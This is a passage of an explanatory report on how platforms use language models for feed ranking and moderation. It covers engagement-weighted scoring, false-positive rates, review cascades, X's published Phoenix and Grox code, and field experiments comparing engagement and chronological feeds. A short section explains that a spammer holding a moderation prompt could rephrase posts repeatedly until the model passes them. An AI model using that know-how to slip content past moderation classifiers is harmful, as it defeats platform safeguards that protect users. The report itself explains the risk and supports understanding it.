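# Language models in content recommendation and moderation: incentives and safeguards

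## How platforms rank and moderate posts, and what language models change

Online platforms decide what their users see through content recommendation and content moderation. Recommendation means selecting and ordering posts or videos for each person, using software called a recommender system, or recommender. Moderation means finding posts and accounts that break the platform's rules, acting on them and handling appeals. Platforms automated much of both jobs years ago, mostly with statistical models built for one narrow task each. They are now handing parts of both to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read, classify and write it. Many of these models also handle images and video.

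### From billions of posts to one feed

No platform can examine every post for every user each time someone opens the app, so a recommender narrows the pool in steps. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe the usual sequence. The platform starts with a pool that can contain billions of items and removes those that violate its rules. Retrieval then collects plausible candidates, using a computation light enough to run over everything that remains. Ranking scores each candidate for this user at this moment and sorts the candidates by score. A last pass filters and reorders the list, for example to stop one source from filling the screen. According to *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, much the same sequence has been the industry's standard design for a decade, with a separately trained model at each main stage.

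A platform expresses its priorities through the score it uses to rank posts. In the traditional design, this score is a weighted sum of predictions. Suppose a platform counts a like as 1 and a reply as 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Another post, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and ranks higher, although fewer people would like it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper by platform practitioners and academics, report that real formulas often have hundreds more terms, and that the industry has no agreed method for finding the weights that would best keep users coming back.

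### Why platforms rank by engagement

Most of the predictions in that sum concern engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. Engagement helps a program choose which post to show someone at a given moment because every post shown returns an immediate signal of whether the user reacted, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. Broader goals a company may have, such as loyal users, advertising income or a healthy public debate, do not help with that choice. Engagement also brings in money on platforms that sell advertising, because users who spend more time there see more advertisements and provide more data for targeting them.

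Ranking posts increases the time people spend on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users' time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, according to evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

Engagement is still a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its owners or users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a formal model of how engagement and what users want can differ. People act partly on impulse and partly on reflection. If they clicked only after reflection, maximising engagement would also maximise what they value. Because they also click on impulse, the platform may end up serving posts that, like junk food, people keep consuming without being better off. A platform typically has no direct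 measure of what its posts are worth to the people who see them.

Evidence from inside Facebook fits this account. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. A year later, an internal Facebook analysis found that items with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale.

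The proxy can mislead a platform even about its own commercial interest. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed whose ranking formula had fewer quality terms. The missing terms mainly demoted clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After one month, these users were more active than other users on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the case, note that experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one to two weeks. A team relying on such a test would have removed the quality terms, and Moehring and colleagues say that companies do reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

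A chronological feed is not necessarily safer. In the 2020 experiment, it raised the share of Facebook views going to untrustworthy sources by 70%, probably because the ranking it replaced included measures of quality as well as engagement predictions.

### The moderation pipeline

Moderation has its own sequence of detection, review, enforcement and appeal. Software or a user's report flags a post. Then a more capable model or a reviewer (a person who judges posts or accounts against the platform's rules) examines it. If the post breaks a rule, the platform removes it, makes it harder to find or suspends the account, and the user can appeal. Many posts skip review and go straight from an automated flag to removal. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) find language models in use or under study throughout this process, for labelling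 training examples, judging doubtful posts, summarising evidence for reviewers, drafting explanations for users and auditing past decisions for bias.

Demotion combines moderation with ranking by leaving a post up but ranking it lower. Its effects are hard to predict. In a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, cutting the chance that someone saw a post by 10% barely changed its total reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold, because people who never see a post cannot pass it on. Users may not notice that their post was demoted, because most posts reach few people anyway, so they are less likely to appeal a mistaken demotion than a mistaken removal.

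Ranking raises a platform's income directly, while moderation is largely a cost, so platforms have a reason to automate moderation whether or not its quality improves. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, puts Meta's expected savings at billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the motive.

### Three meanings of "using a language model"

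Some platforms use only the design of a language model. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and engineers can train the same kind of network on sequences of user actions to predict the next video watched or post liked. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes ranking rebuilt in this form, and X has adapted the network of the language model Grok-1 to rank its feed. Such a system is called a generative recommender if it produces the next items directly, as a language model produces the next words. Several of the generative recommenders listed in *TGR* replace both retrieval and ranking.

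Models trained purely on user actions are appealing because larger versions tend to recommend better, though they also need more computing power. Language coverage is a minor issue for these models, because a like looks the same in Tamil and in English. But they can't follow a written instruction to show fewer insults, so engineers have to change the weights on their predictions or change the training. They are also harder to inspect, since published code may reveal the architecture without explaining why a particular person saw a particular post. Unless someone changes the objective, they still optimize for engagement.

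A labelling model reads the post itself and attaches a category or score, such as "harassment" or "informative". Moderators can use the label as a flag, and a recommender can use it as one more term in the ranking. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces how this work developed. Lists of banned words came first. They were easy to explain but ignored context, so they missed deliberate misspellings and removed slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. Classifiers trained on human-labelled examples followed, and then language models, which understand context much more broadly because of their initial training on ordinary text.

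Labelling is comparatively cheap because one label can serve every viewer of a post. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that a language model was more than ten times cheaper than a human-only workflow and about fifteen times faster, at comparable quality. Language coverage is more contested. Meta says its systems understand 98% of the languages used online, up from about 80 languages before, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*. Employees quoted in Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) say the systems misread context especially often outside English. These claims could both be true, because processing a language is easier than judging sarcasm in it. A conventional labelling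 model needs new examples and retraining for each new rule. Outsiders with a labelled test set can measure its errors if the platform lets them run it, but a score alone doesn't explain the decision.

The most flexible arrangement gives a general model written instructions along with each post. In moderation this is called policy as prompt, because the model receives the rule in its prompt instead of learning it from labelled examples. In a feed, the instructed model usually works as a reranker, reordering a list that another system has chosen. Dave Willner, formerly of Facebook and OpenAI, told a 2025 conference that policy as prompt lets platforms test a policy change instantly, whereas retraining older classifiers or outsourced moderators takes months (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*).

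When a model has to process the rule as well as the post, each decision takes more computation, and rules are long. Keydar and colleagues found that Facebook's public section on hate speech grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, found that frontier models such as GPT-5 scored near the top but could be too slow and expensive for live use. These general models also have broad language training, but Bernard notes that nobody had measured the effects across languages and cultures.

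Language models make moderation easier to inspect on the surface, because anyone with access can read the rule and the model can write out a justification. But the model may not apply the rule as its drafters meant it. Kath and colleagues cite research in which one model rated the same implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. Keydar and colleagues use the phrase "rules by the millions" for the tiny, context-dependent distinctions that no policy team wrote and no regulator could read through.

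### Why most removals can be wrong

Prevalence, the share of content or of views that breaks the rules, is usually very low, which makes moderation harder for any of these models. Dobi and colleagues measure it by views, so a violating post counts in proportion to how often it was seen. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives a starting prevalence of around 0.06% for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

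Suppose a hypothetical platform receives 1 billion posts a day, of which 1 million (0.1%) break the rules and 999 million are permitted. A model catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted posts, and the platform removes everything the model flags. The platform then correctly removes 900,000 posts and wrongly removes 4,995,000, which are false positives. Only about 15% of the removals are correct, even though the model is right about 99.5% of permitted posts.

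Catching more violations would hardly help. If the model found all one million but had the same rate of false positives, only 17% of its removals would be correct. Reducing wrongful flags from 0.5% to 0.01% of permitted posts would raise the share of correct removals to 90%. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest therefore tune their instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while setting a minimum for how many violations the model must find.

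False positives also distort estimates of how common violations are. If the invented platform used its model to estimate prevalence, it would report 0.59% of posts as violating, almost six times the true level. If it knows the model's detection and false-positive rates from a sample that people have checked, it can correct the estimate by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing the result by the difference between the two rates. Here that gives (0.5895 − 0.5) / (90 − 0.5) = 0.1%.

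Published error rates depend heavily on the denominator. On this platform, five million wrong removals are 85% of all removals but 0.5% of all posts. Meta has published both kinds of rate. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter, while its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means roughly one in every eleven or twelve actions was wrong.

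### Second checks and repeated errors

Suppose the invented platform checks each flagged post again before removing it, and this second check confirms 95% of the real violations. How much the check helps then depends on how many false positives it clears. The table compares a check that clears 90% of them with one that makes most of the same mistakes as the first model and so clears only 20%.

| Arrangement | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Share of removals that are right |
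|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 900,000 | 4,995,000 | 15% |
| Second check clears 90% of false positives | 855,000 | 499,500 | 63% |
| Second check clears 20% of false positives | 855,000 | 3,996,000 | 18% |

Either check leaves another 45,000 violations online and requires 5.9 million reviews a day. At half a minute each, those reviews take about 49,000 hours, or about 6,000 eight-hour shifts.

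Platforms therefore build cascades, in which cheap models handle easy cases and pass hard ones to more expensive models or to people. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models with human reviewers on video and found that every model was much cheaper than the people, and that compact models were cheaper still with no loss of accuracy. The difficult part is deciding which cases to pass on. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this by minimising total cost, escalating a case when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review. If a platform decides that a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, any decision with more than a 10% chance of being wrong should go to a person. But because the platform sets that figure, it also decides whether to count the loss to someone whose account is removed.

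A cascade also works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested this on seven sets of harmful and harmless items. For every model, setting aside the half of the items it was least confident about lowered the error rate on the rest, though by widely varying amounts. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, which matters because confident mistakes pass through a cascade without review.

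Such mistakes can affect many posts, because one model applies the same learned distinctions to all of them. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B, another, missed 54% of harmful ones. Error rates on a platform would differ, since the test items were balanced between harmful and harmless and some were chosen to provoke false alarms. But repeating the runs with different random seeds barely changed either error rate, and that stability does carry over. Bernard describes a concrete example from the computer scientist Kristina Gligoric and her colleagues, who found that language models mistook counterspeech, posts that quote an offensive view in order to oppose it, for the view itself in at least 15–20% of cases. A model that makes this error on a widely shared rebuttal can repeat it on every copy.

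Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they share some of them because they receive the same training. But people labelling subtle abuse agree only moderately, as Kath and colleagues report, so their mistakes vary more than a single model's. This makes decisions less consistent, but it helps on appeal, because a second person may well see what the first one missed. An appeal that returns to the same model with the same instructions will mostly produce the same decision.

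One advantage of a repeated error is that engineers can fix it everywhere at once after someone finds it. Gligoric's team substantially reduced the confusion over counterspeech by having the models reason step by step before answering. To find such errors, people need to judge a sample of posts independently of the model. Pinterest, for example, compares its labelling model's output with the majority vote of three human labels before relying on the model for a new policy, and keeps checking the model's decisions afterwards.

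## X's For You feed: a language-model design trained to predict engagement

X, formerly Twitter, opens on a feed called For You, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. X published code for this feed on GitHub in January, May and August 2026. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), no other major social network has opened parts of its recommender in this way. The code lets outsiders trace in unusual detail how a feed works when its ranking model has a language model's design and is trained to predict engagement.

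### From a request to a list of candidates

When someone opens the app, a program called Home Mixer starts assembling the feed. X explains in the notes accompanying its code that Home Mixer first fetches the accounts and topics the person follows, the posts X has recently shown them and, most importantly, a record of what they liked, replied to or shared. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, this record covers the last 128 posts the person engaged with.

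Home Mixer then draws candidates from two main sources. Thunder keeps recent posts from all users in memory and returns those by accounts the user follows in less than a millisecond. Phoenix retrieval searches for posts by accounts the user doesn't follow.

To limit the computation this search needs, Phoenix retrieval uses two encoders, one for the user and their history and one for each post. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Phoenix multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products to estimate how well a post suits the user. Suppose embeddings had only two entries and the user's was (0.9, 0.1). A post at (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, while a post at (0.2, 0.9) would score 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27, so Phoenix would fetch the first post ahead of the second. The small demonstration model that X released in May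 uses embeddings with 256 entries.

A post's embedding doesn't depend on the user, so X can compute it once and reuse it for everyone. This makes the search fast, but it is fairly coarse because neither encoder processes the user and the post together.

Home Mixer adds details such as the author's name and the length of a video. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, paywalled posts, posts the user wrote or has already seen, and posts that come from blocked or muted accounts or contain muted words. The remaining posts go to the ranker.

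### What Phoenix borrows from Grok-1

The Phoenix ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. X adapted its code from Grok-1, which Musk's AI company xAI had released openly. A transformer's central operation is attention, which calculates how relevant the items in a sequence are to one another and combines their information accordingly. The items are pieces of text in a language model, but in Phoenix they are the user's past engagements followed by the candidate posts. The network then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each candidate, among other actions.

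Phoenix learns relevance from sequences of engagement, not from the Grok chatbot reading each post and forming an opinion of it. Their shared ancestry has caused some confusion about this. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the score now depends on how likely "Grok thinks" a user is to like or share a post, which could suggest that the chatbot judges each one. Phoenix finds the embeddings it needs with hash functions, which convert an identifier into a position in a table of fixed size, so X doesn't need a new row for every post. Two identifiers can land on the same row, but X uses several hash functions at once, so they are unlikely to share all their rows.

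According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, Twitter's engineers defined hundreds of features by hand for the older ranker, such as whether a post contained images or how many followers its author had. X says it has now removed every hand-engineered feature and most other manual rules, which simplifies its data systems. The change also makes the ranking harder to interpret. Anyone could check the old ranker's code to see whether it considered follower counts. If Phoenix favours large accounts, it does so through parameters learned from past engagement, so the preference won't be visible in the code.

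Phoenix scores a batch of candidate posts together but blocks attention between them, so each post's score can depend on the user's history but not on the other candidates. Without that block, the predicted chance of a like for a post about a football match might change because three other football posts were in the same batch. Because a post's score for a given user is the same in any batch, X can store and reuse it.

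The drawback is that Phoenix doesn't evaluate the feed as a whole. It can't learn from the batch that a person would tolerate one angry post but not ten in a row. After the scoring, Home Mixer addresses a narrow version of this problem by lowering the scores of repeated posts from the same author. It also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Then it sorts the list, keeps the top posts and runs final filters. These remove deleted posts, spam and violent or gory material, and reduce the number of branches shown from the same conversation.

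### How the weighted score works

X's notes from May list 15 predictions for each post. Eleven concern reactions that X wants: a like, reply, repost, quote, click, profile visit, video view, expanded photo, share, pause on the post or new follow. The other four are the chances that the user will mark the post "not interested", mute the author, block the author or report the post. Home Mixer combines them in one sum:

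score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The symbol Σ means the sum of the products for all the actions. Weights are positive for wanted reactions and negative for unwanted ones. The details vary between versions. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring*, a third-party guide, quotes code with 18 actions and an offset added after the sum. An offset that is the same for every post doesn't change the order of the posts, so the examples below omit it.

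X first published the production weights for this system in August. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Other readers' transcriptions of the file fit that ratio, with 20 for a copied link and 0.5 for a like. X has since changed the weights repeatedly. By early December, users who follow the repository were reporting 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Those two figures rest on the users' reading of the code, but they are enough to show how the formula behaves.

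Take two posts and, for simplicity, only these two predictions.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 8% | 10% |
| Predicted chance of "not interested" | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Contribution of the like | +0.057 | +0.071 |
| Contribution of "not interested" | −0.028 | −0.111 |
| Score | +0.029 | −0.041 |

Post B is more likely to get a like, but it ranks lower because a small chance of annoying the viewer outweighs the difference. At these weights, one "not interested" cancels about 79 likes. A post with a 10% chance of a like scores below zero if the chance of "not interested" exceeds about 0.13%, or roughly one viewer in 790.

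The score therefore depends heavily on how accurately Phoenix predicts rare events. If the true chance of "not interested" for post B were 0.1% and Phoenix predicted 0.2%, post B's score would fall from +0.015 to −0.041. This error of one viewer in a thousand would lower the score by almost as much as likes add to post A's score.

The published weights apply to predictions, so one person tapping "not interested" doesn't subtract 55.72 from a post's score, although the tap does enter that person's history and may affect later predictions. An action with a large weight can also have little effect on the score if it's unlikely to happen. In the August transcriptions, a report has a weight of −234, but a 0.001% chance of a report lowers the score by only 0.002.

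Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a change in one weight over time is easy to misjudge. The penalty for "not interested" weakened relative to likes between August and December, even though its reported size grew from −43.2 to −55.72, because the weight of a like rose faster. It took about 86 likes to offset one "not interested" in August and about 79 in December.

A post's reach also isn't proportional to its score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* made this point about the code Twitter released in 2023, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The gain in reach could have been smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, because people's reactions to a post affect who sees it next. Similarly, a copied link may count 40 times as much as a like without bringing 40 times as many readers.

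### Whose annoyance counts

All four negative weights apply to predictions about the person viewing the feed. They lower the rank of posts that this viewer is likely to reject, but not of posts that the viewer enjoys and that harm someone else.

For a post that mocks a minority, Phoenix might predict a 12% chance of a like and a 0.02% chance of "not interested" from a viewer who enjoys such jokes. With the December weights, the post scores +0.074 for that viewer, higher than both posts in the table. For a member of the mocked group, both predictions might be 1%, for a score of −0.550. The feed would show the post to people who enjoy it and hide it from those most likely to object, and both groups might be content with their feeds. X could also receive fewer reports, because people who would object to the post wouldn't see it.

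The same gap affects false rumours. A viewer who believes a rumour may like it, copy the link and send it to friends, and each of those predicted reactions raises the post's score. The score leaves out the reactions of the person the rumour is about, unless that person is the viewer.

How often this happens on the real platform has to be measured. A study reported in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) connected the ragebait in people's feeds to X's pursuit of engagement. A reasonable defense of the formula is that a ranker should give viewers what they want and moderation should deal with harm to others. X's design more or less follows that division, so protecting third parties depends on how well a separate system finds and labels harmful posts.

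### Grox, the service that reads posts

X added that system, called Grox, to the public code in May. It contains classifiers, encoders that produce embeddings, and software for running them as scheduled tasks. X uses it to detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce its rules. Phoenix has a language model's design but learns from reactions, while Grox uses models to examine a post's content, much like the labelling models other platforms use for moderation.

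A label can remove a post from the feed, restrict who sees it, or change its score. According to early-December readings of the code, X's Grok-based spam check labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. When a post is labeled as reply bait, the ranking is meant to ignore its predicted replies.

The reply-bait label could greatly reduce a post's score. In the August transcriptions, an ordinary reply has a weight of 5. A post with an 8% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply would then score 0.04 from likes and 0.20 from replies, for a total of 0.24. With the label, it would keep only the 0.04. It is unclear whether X has turned the rule on. The labels first appeared in November, disabled. X's servers now look them up for the 200 leading candidates while building a feed, but the public code doesn't include the last switch in the ranking.

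Reply bait is a typical failure of a proxy objective. X counts replies because they usually indicate interest, so some authors ask for replies they have no interest in reading. Using a model to detect such posts addresses this weakness without changing the objective. The model can also harm authors by mislabeling sincere posts. A doctor who ends a post by asking readers about their experience may sound a lot like someone farming replies, and a wrong label would remove most of the post's score.

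### What each release contained

In 2023, a few months after buying Twitter, Musk published a version of its feed code and said he would keep it up to date. According to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026), that release was partial and X never updated it. However, it disclosed the weights given to different kinds of engagement, which the next release, almost three years later, did not. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the 2023 code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

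In January 2026, X published the new Phoenix design but left out the weights "for security reasons", Engadget reported. The release also omitted the trained model and any information about the training data. Musk promised an update every four weeks with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

X made its next large release in May. Machine Learning At Scale, an engineering newsletter, described it as the change from an "open source dump" to a "runnable system". X added a single program that runs retrieval and then ranking, a small trained version of Phoenix, Grox, and the code that places advertisements between posts and is meant to keep them away from sensitive material.

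On 13 August X published the weights and many of the filters. The code grew to about 10 to 15 times its previous size, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" at how much the company was releasing, and that X's engineers would consider code changes proposed by the public.

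| | January | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the feed's pipeline | Published | Published, with new parts | Published in much more detail |
| Weights in the score | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| A ranker that outsiders can run | None | Small trained model | Outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix |
| Learned parameters of the live Phoenix | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
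| Grok systems that predict rule violations | Absent | Grox framework published | Working systems withheld |

The entry for the live parameters in August relies on *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the code. According to this inventory, X published the names of Grox's tasks but not its models' prompts, and replaced several severity cut-offs with a dummy value of 9.99. If this is right, outsiders can see that X applies a threshold but not how severe a post must be to reach it.

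### The move towards reading time

In October 2026 Musk announced changes to two steps in Phoenix. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* explains that a new ranking model better predicts how long someone will view a post, and that a new retrieval model has learned to find posts that people read to the end.

The retrieval change may matter as much as the ranking change, since the ranker only scores posts that retrieval collects. Under the new training, a long explanation with few likes could reach the ranker because earlier readers finished it. That might help small accounts whose posts people read without reacting.

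Viewing time also has advantages over likes and replies. Most people read far more posts than they react to, so viewing time gives X information about quiet users, and using it makes reply bait less useful. But a person can spend a minute on a post out of interest, disbelief or anger, and viewing time doesn't distinguish between them, while a like is at least deliberate. Tom's Guide similarly says that an outrageous claim or a drawn-out story can hold attention as effectively as a useful explanation.

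Musk accompanied the announcement with a chart of the total seconds users spend on X each day, and claimed exponential growth. Tom's Guide notes that nobody has independently verified the figures, that the data shown don't establish exponential growth, and that Musk gave no evidence separating the effect of the new models from the effects of other changes. X hasn't disclosed how much influence the new models have compared with likes and reposts.

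The October change also shows a limit of publishing weights. X can change the feed by training Phoenix on a different target while leaving every weight the same, so someone comparing the weights before and after would see no difference.

### What published code can settle

Musk argues that the releases build trust by making the system open. X said in August that it wanted people to judge for themselves whether the platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see particular posts.

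Researchers objected strongly to the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency because nobody could use it for an audit. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks to test alternative ranking methods, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data because a model trained on biased data may reproduce the bias whatever the surrounding code does.

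Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, wrote in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier code openly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the new design, such preferences no longer need to appear in the code, because a model trained on engagement learns to favour whatever attracts reactions. Wiedemann expects this to benefit populist and right-wing accounts, because he thinks their emotional and insulting posts attract a disproportionate share of reactions.

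Suppose Phoenix overestimates the chance of a like by a tenth whenever a post supports one particular party. Post A from the earlier example, with a true chance of 8%, would get a prediction of 8.8%, and its score would rise from about 0.029 to 0.034. Across millions of posts, this would give that party a systematic advantage, but an auditor who read the entire formula would find no mention of any party.

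So Wiedemann is right that the code can't rule out political bias. His claim about which side benefits is harder to assess from the code, because it depends on how X's users react and on what Phoenix has learned from them. An auditor would need the live model, or experiments that compare what the feed shows with what a different ranking would have shown.

By August X had addressed some of these complaints. It had restored the weights, which were among the main omissions in January, and its release of a small model in May had partly answered Lazzaroni's complaint about the missing model. X also gave outside researchers early access to the August code. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that, according to X, these researchers trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system independently.

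That test is useful evidence that the published code is complete enough to produce a working ranker. It is little help in judging fairness on X, because two copies of Phoenix with identical code will learn different preferences from different data. Releasing the original data would be difficult, since a record of what millions of people liked, lingered on and reported is highly personal. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code on GitHub matches what X's servers run, although Coleman says the platform uses it for ranking every day.

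The August release does let readers check specific claims about the formula. If a creator says that X rewards bookmarks, anyone can look up the weight. After the January release, posts with growth advice based on the code spread widely on X, including one with more than 350,000 views. Thickstun pointed out that nobody could have drawn such conclusions from what X had published. Readers can now test at least some of that advice against the weights.

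### Why X withholds its rule checks

X's August release excludes the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, which draws on TechCrunch. X says it withheld them because bad actors could use them to get around the rules or create spam.

The concern is reasonable. A spammer who had the prompt and access to a similar model could test a message, change a few words and repeat until the model passed it, without posting anything that X could notice. The weights are harder to exploit. A spammer who knows that a copied link is worth 20 points still has to get people to copy it, and Phoenix bases its prediction on each viewer's history.

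Gaming the feed is still possible, though. Once users knew that a copied link counted 40 times as much as a like, they had a reason to ask their followers to copy links. By early December, readers of the code had found a reference to a check for "copy link bait". Such a check is what one would expect if publishing the weight led some users to exploit it, but the order of events doesn't prove that publication caused the problem, since people posted engagement bait long before 2026.

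Secrecy also prevents outsiders from examining the part of the code that matters most for determining who bears X's errors. The score contains no term for harm to third parties, so their protection depends largely on the withheld systems, which can also reduce an author's reach by mistake. X could keep the prompts private and still publish how often its labels are wrong, by language and by type of rule, because an average error rate helps spammers very little. It could also let vetted researchers run test posts through the system under supervision.

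X instead lets individual users check their own labels with a tool on a settings page called Under the Hood. The tool is a response to complaints about shadowbanning, or demotion without notice. X began testing it in August (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their...*), starting with a random group of accounts at least a year old. Users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file listing any labels X applied to their account or posts in that period. In September, X added notices for posts whose visibility it had reduced because of local law (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

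The tool gives an author who finds a spam label on a harmless post something specific to dispute. It doesn't show why the label was applied, however, because the model's instructions for applying it are private. Coleman suggests that users give a language model the public code and their own data and ask what affects their posts. That may well help people who can't read the file's technical format. The language model would still have no access to Grox's prompts or the live Phoenix, so it could explain what a label does but only guess why the post received one.

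An empty file is also easy to misinterpret. Phoenix can give a post a low score because it predicts that few people will react, and this leaves no label. An author with an empty file and very few readers can rule out the labels that the file covers, but can't use the tool to check whether Phoenix predicted their audience's reactions correctly.

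## What engagement ranking shows people: field experiments on Twitter and X

Outsiders can see from the published weights which reactions X's ranker optimizes for, but not whether people want the resulting feed or how it affects them. Researchers have studied both questions by comparing the engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. The two main studies used data from 2023, before X replaced its ranker with Phoenix.

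### Two timelines for the same person

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranker would have shown each person, hiding them from view as it did. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these posts in random order.

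Both timelines belonged to the same person, so the comparison controls for whom that person had chosen to follow. It measures what the ranker selects and people's immediate reactions. It can't detect lasting effects because the researchers didn't ask anyone to use one feed for weeks.

The largest difference was in anger, which posts in the engagement timeline expressed more strongly, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average anger score in the engagement timeline would be higher than about 68% of scores in the chronological one. Among political posts, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The engagement timeline also contained more hostility towards political out-groups (by 0.24). After reading its posts, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

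Readers became angrier too, by 0.27. The researchers had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a platform would settle on a ranking that puts people in a good mood so that they come back. They were partly right, since readers also felt a little happier (0.12). The pattern was the same when GPT-4, rather than the readers, answered the questions about the posts' content, so it doesn't depend only on how readers perceived the posts.

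### What people say they want

For each post, participants also said whether they wanted to see posts like it. They rated the engagement timeline slightly higher than the chronological one overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but 0.18 standard deviations lower for political posts. These results support the common claim that engagement ranking shows people what they don't want only for political posts. Twitter's tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement timeline, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they valued its political posts.

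Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each reader from the same twenty or so posts. A post scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring posts made up the feed. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline. But nearly all the improvement came from removing posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between this feed and the engagement timeline.

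A small change to the method mostly avoided this problem. Posts could get only three possible scores, so ties were frequent. If someone said yes to 14 posts, for example, the program had to choose ten of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more posts from their own side. A platform might do better still, because it could search far more posts for civil ones from the other side. Half of the posts available in this study had come from the engagement ranker.

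Other studies find a gap between engagement and stated preference. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured feeds around the values they wanted to see, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritise, and they thought about the balance of the feed as a whole. Asking people about one post at a time may miss their views on balance, since someone might want to hear from opponents but still reject every post an opponent has written.

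### Switching the algorithm on and off

To learn how a feed affects people over time, researchers need to assign them to one at random. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did so in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. At the time, X let users choose between the algorithmic For You tab and a chronological Following tab. YouGov, a survey company, recruited active American users, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

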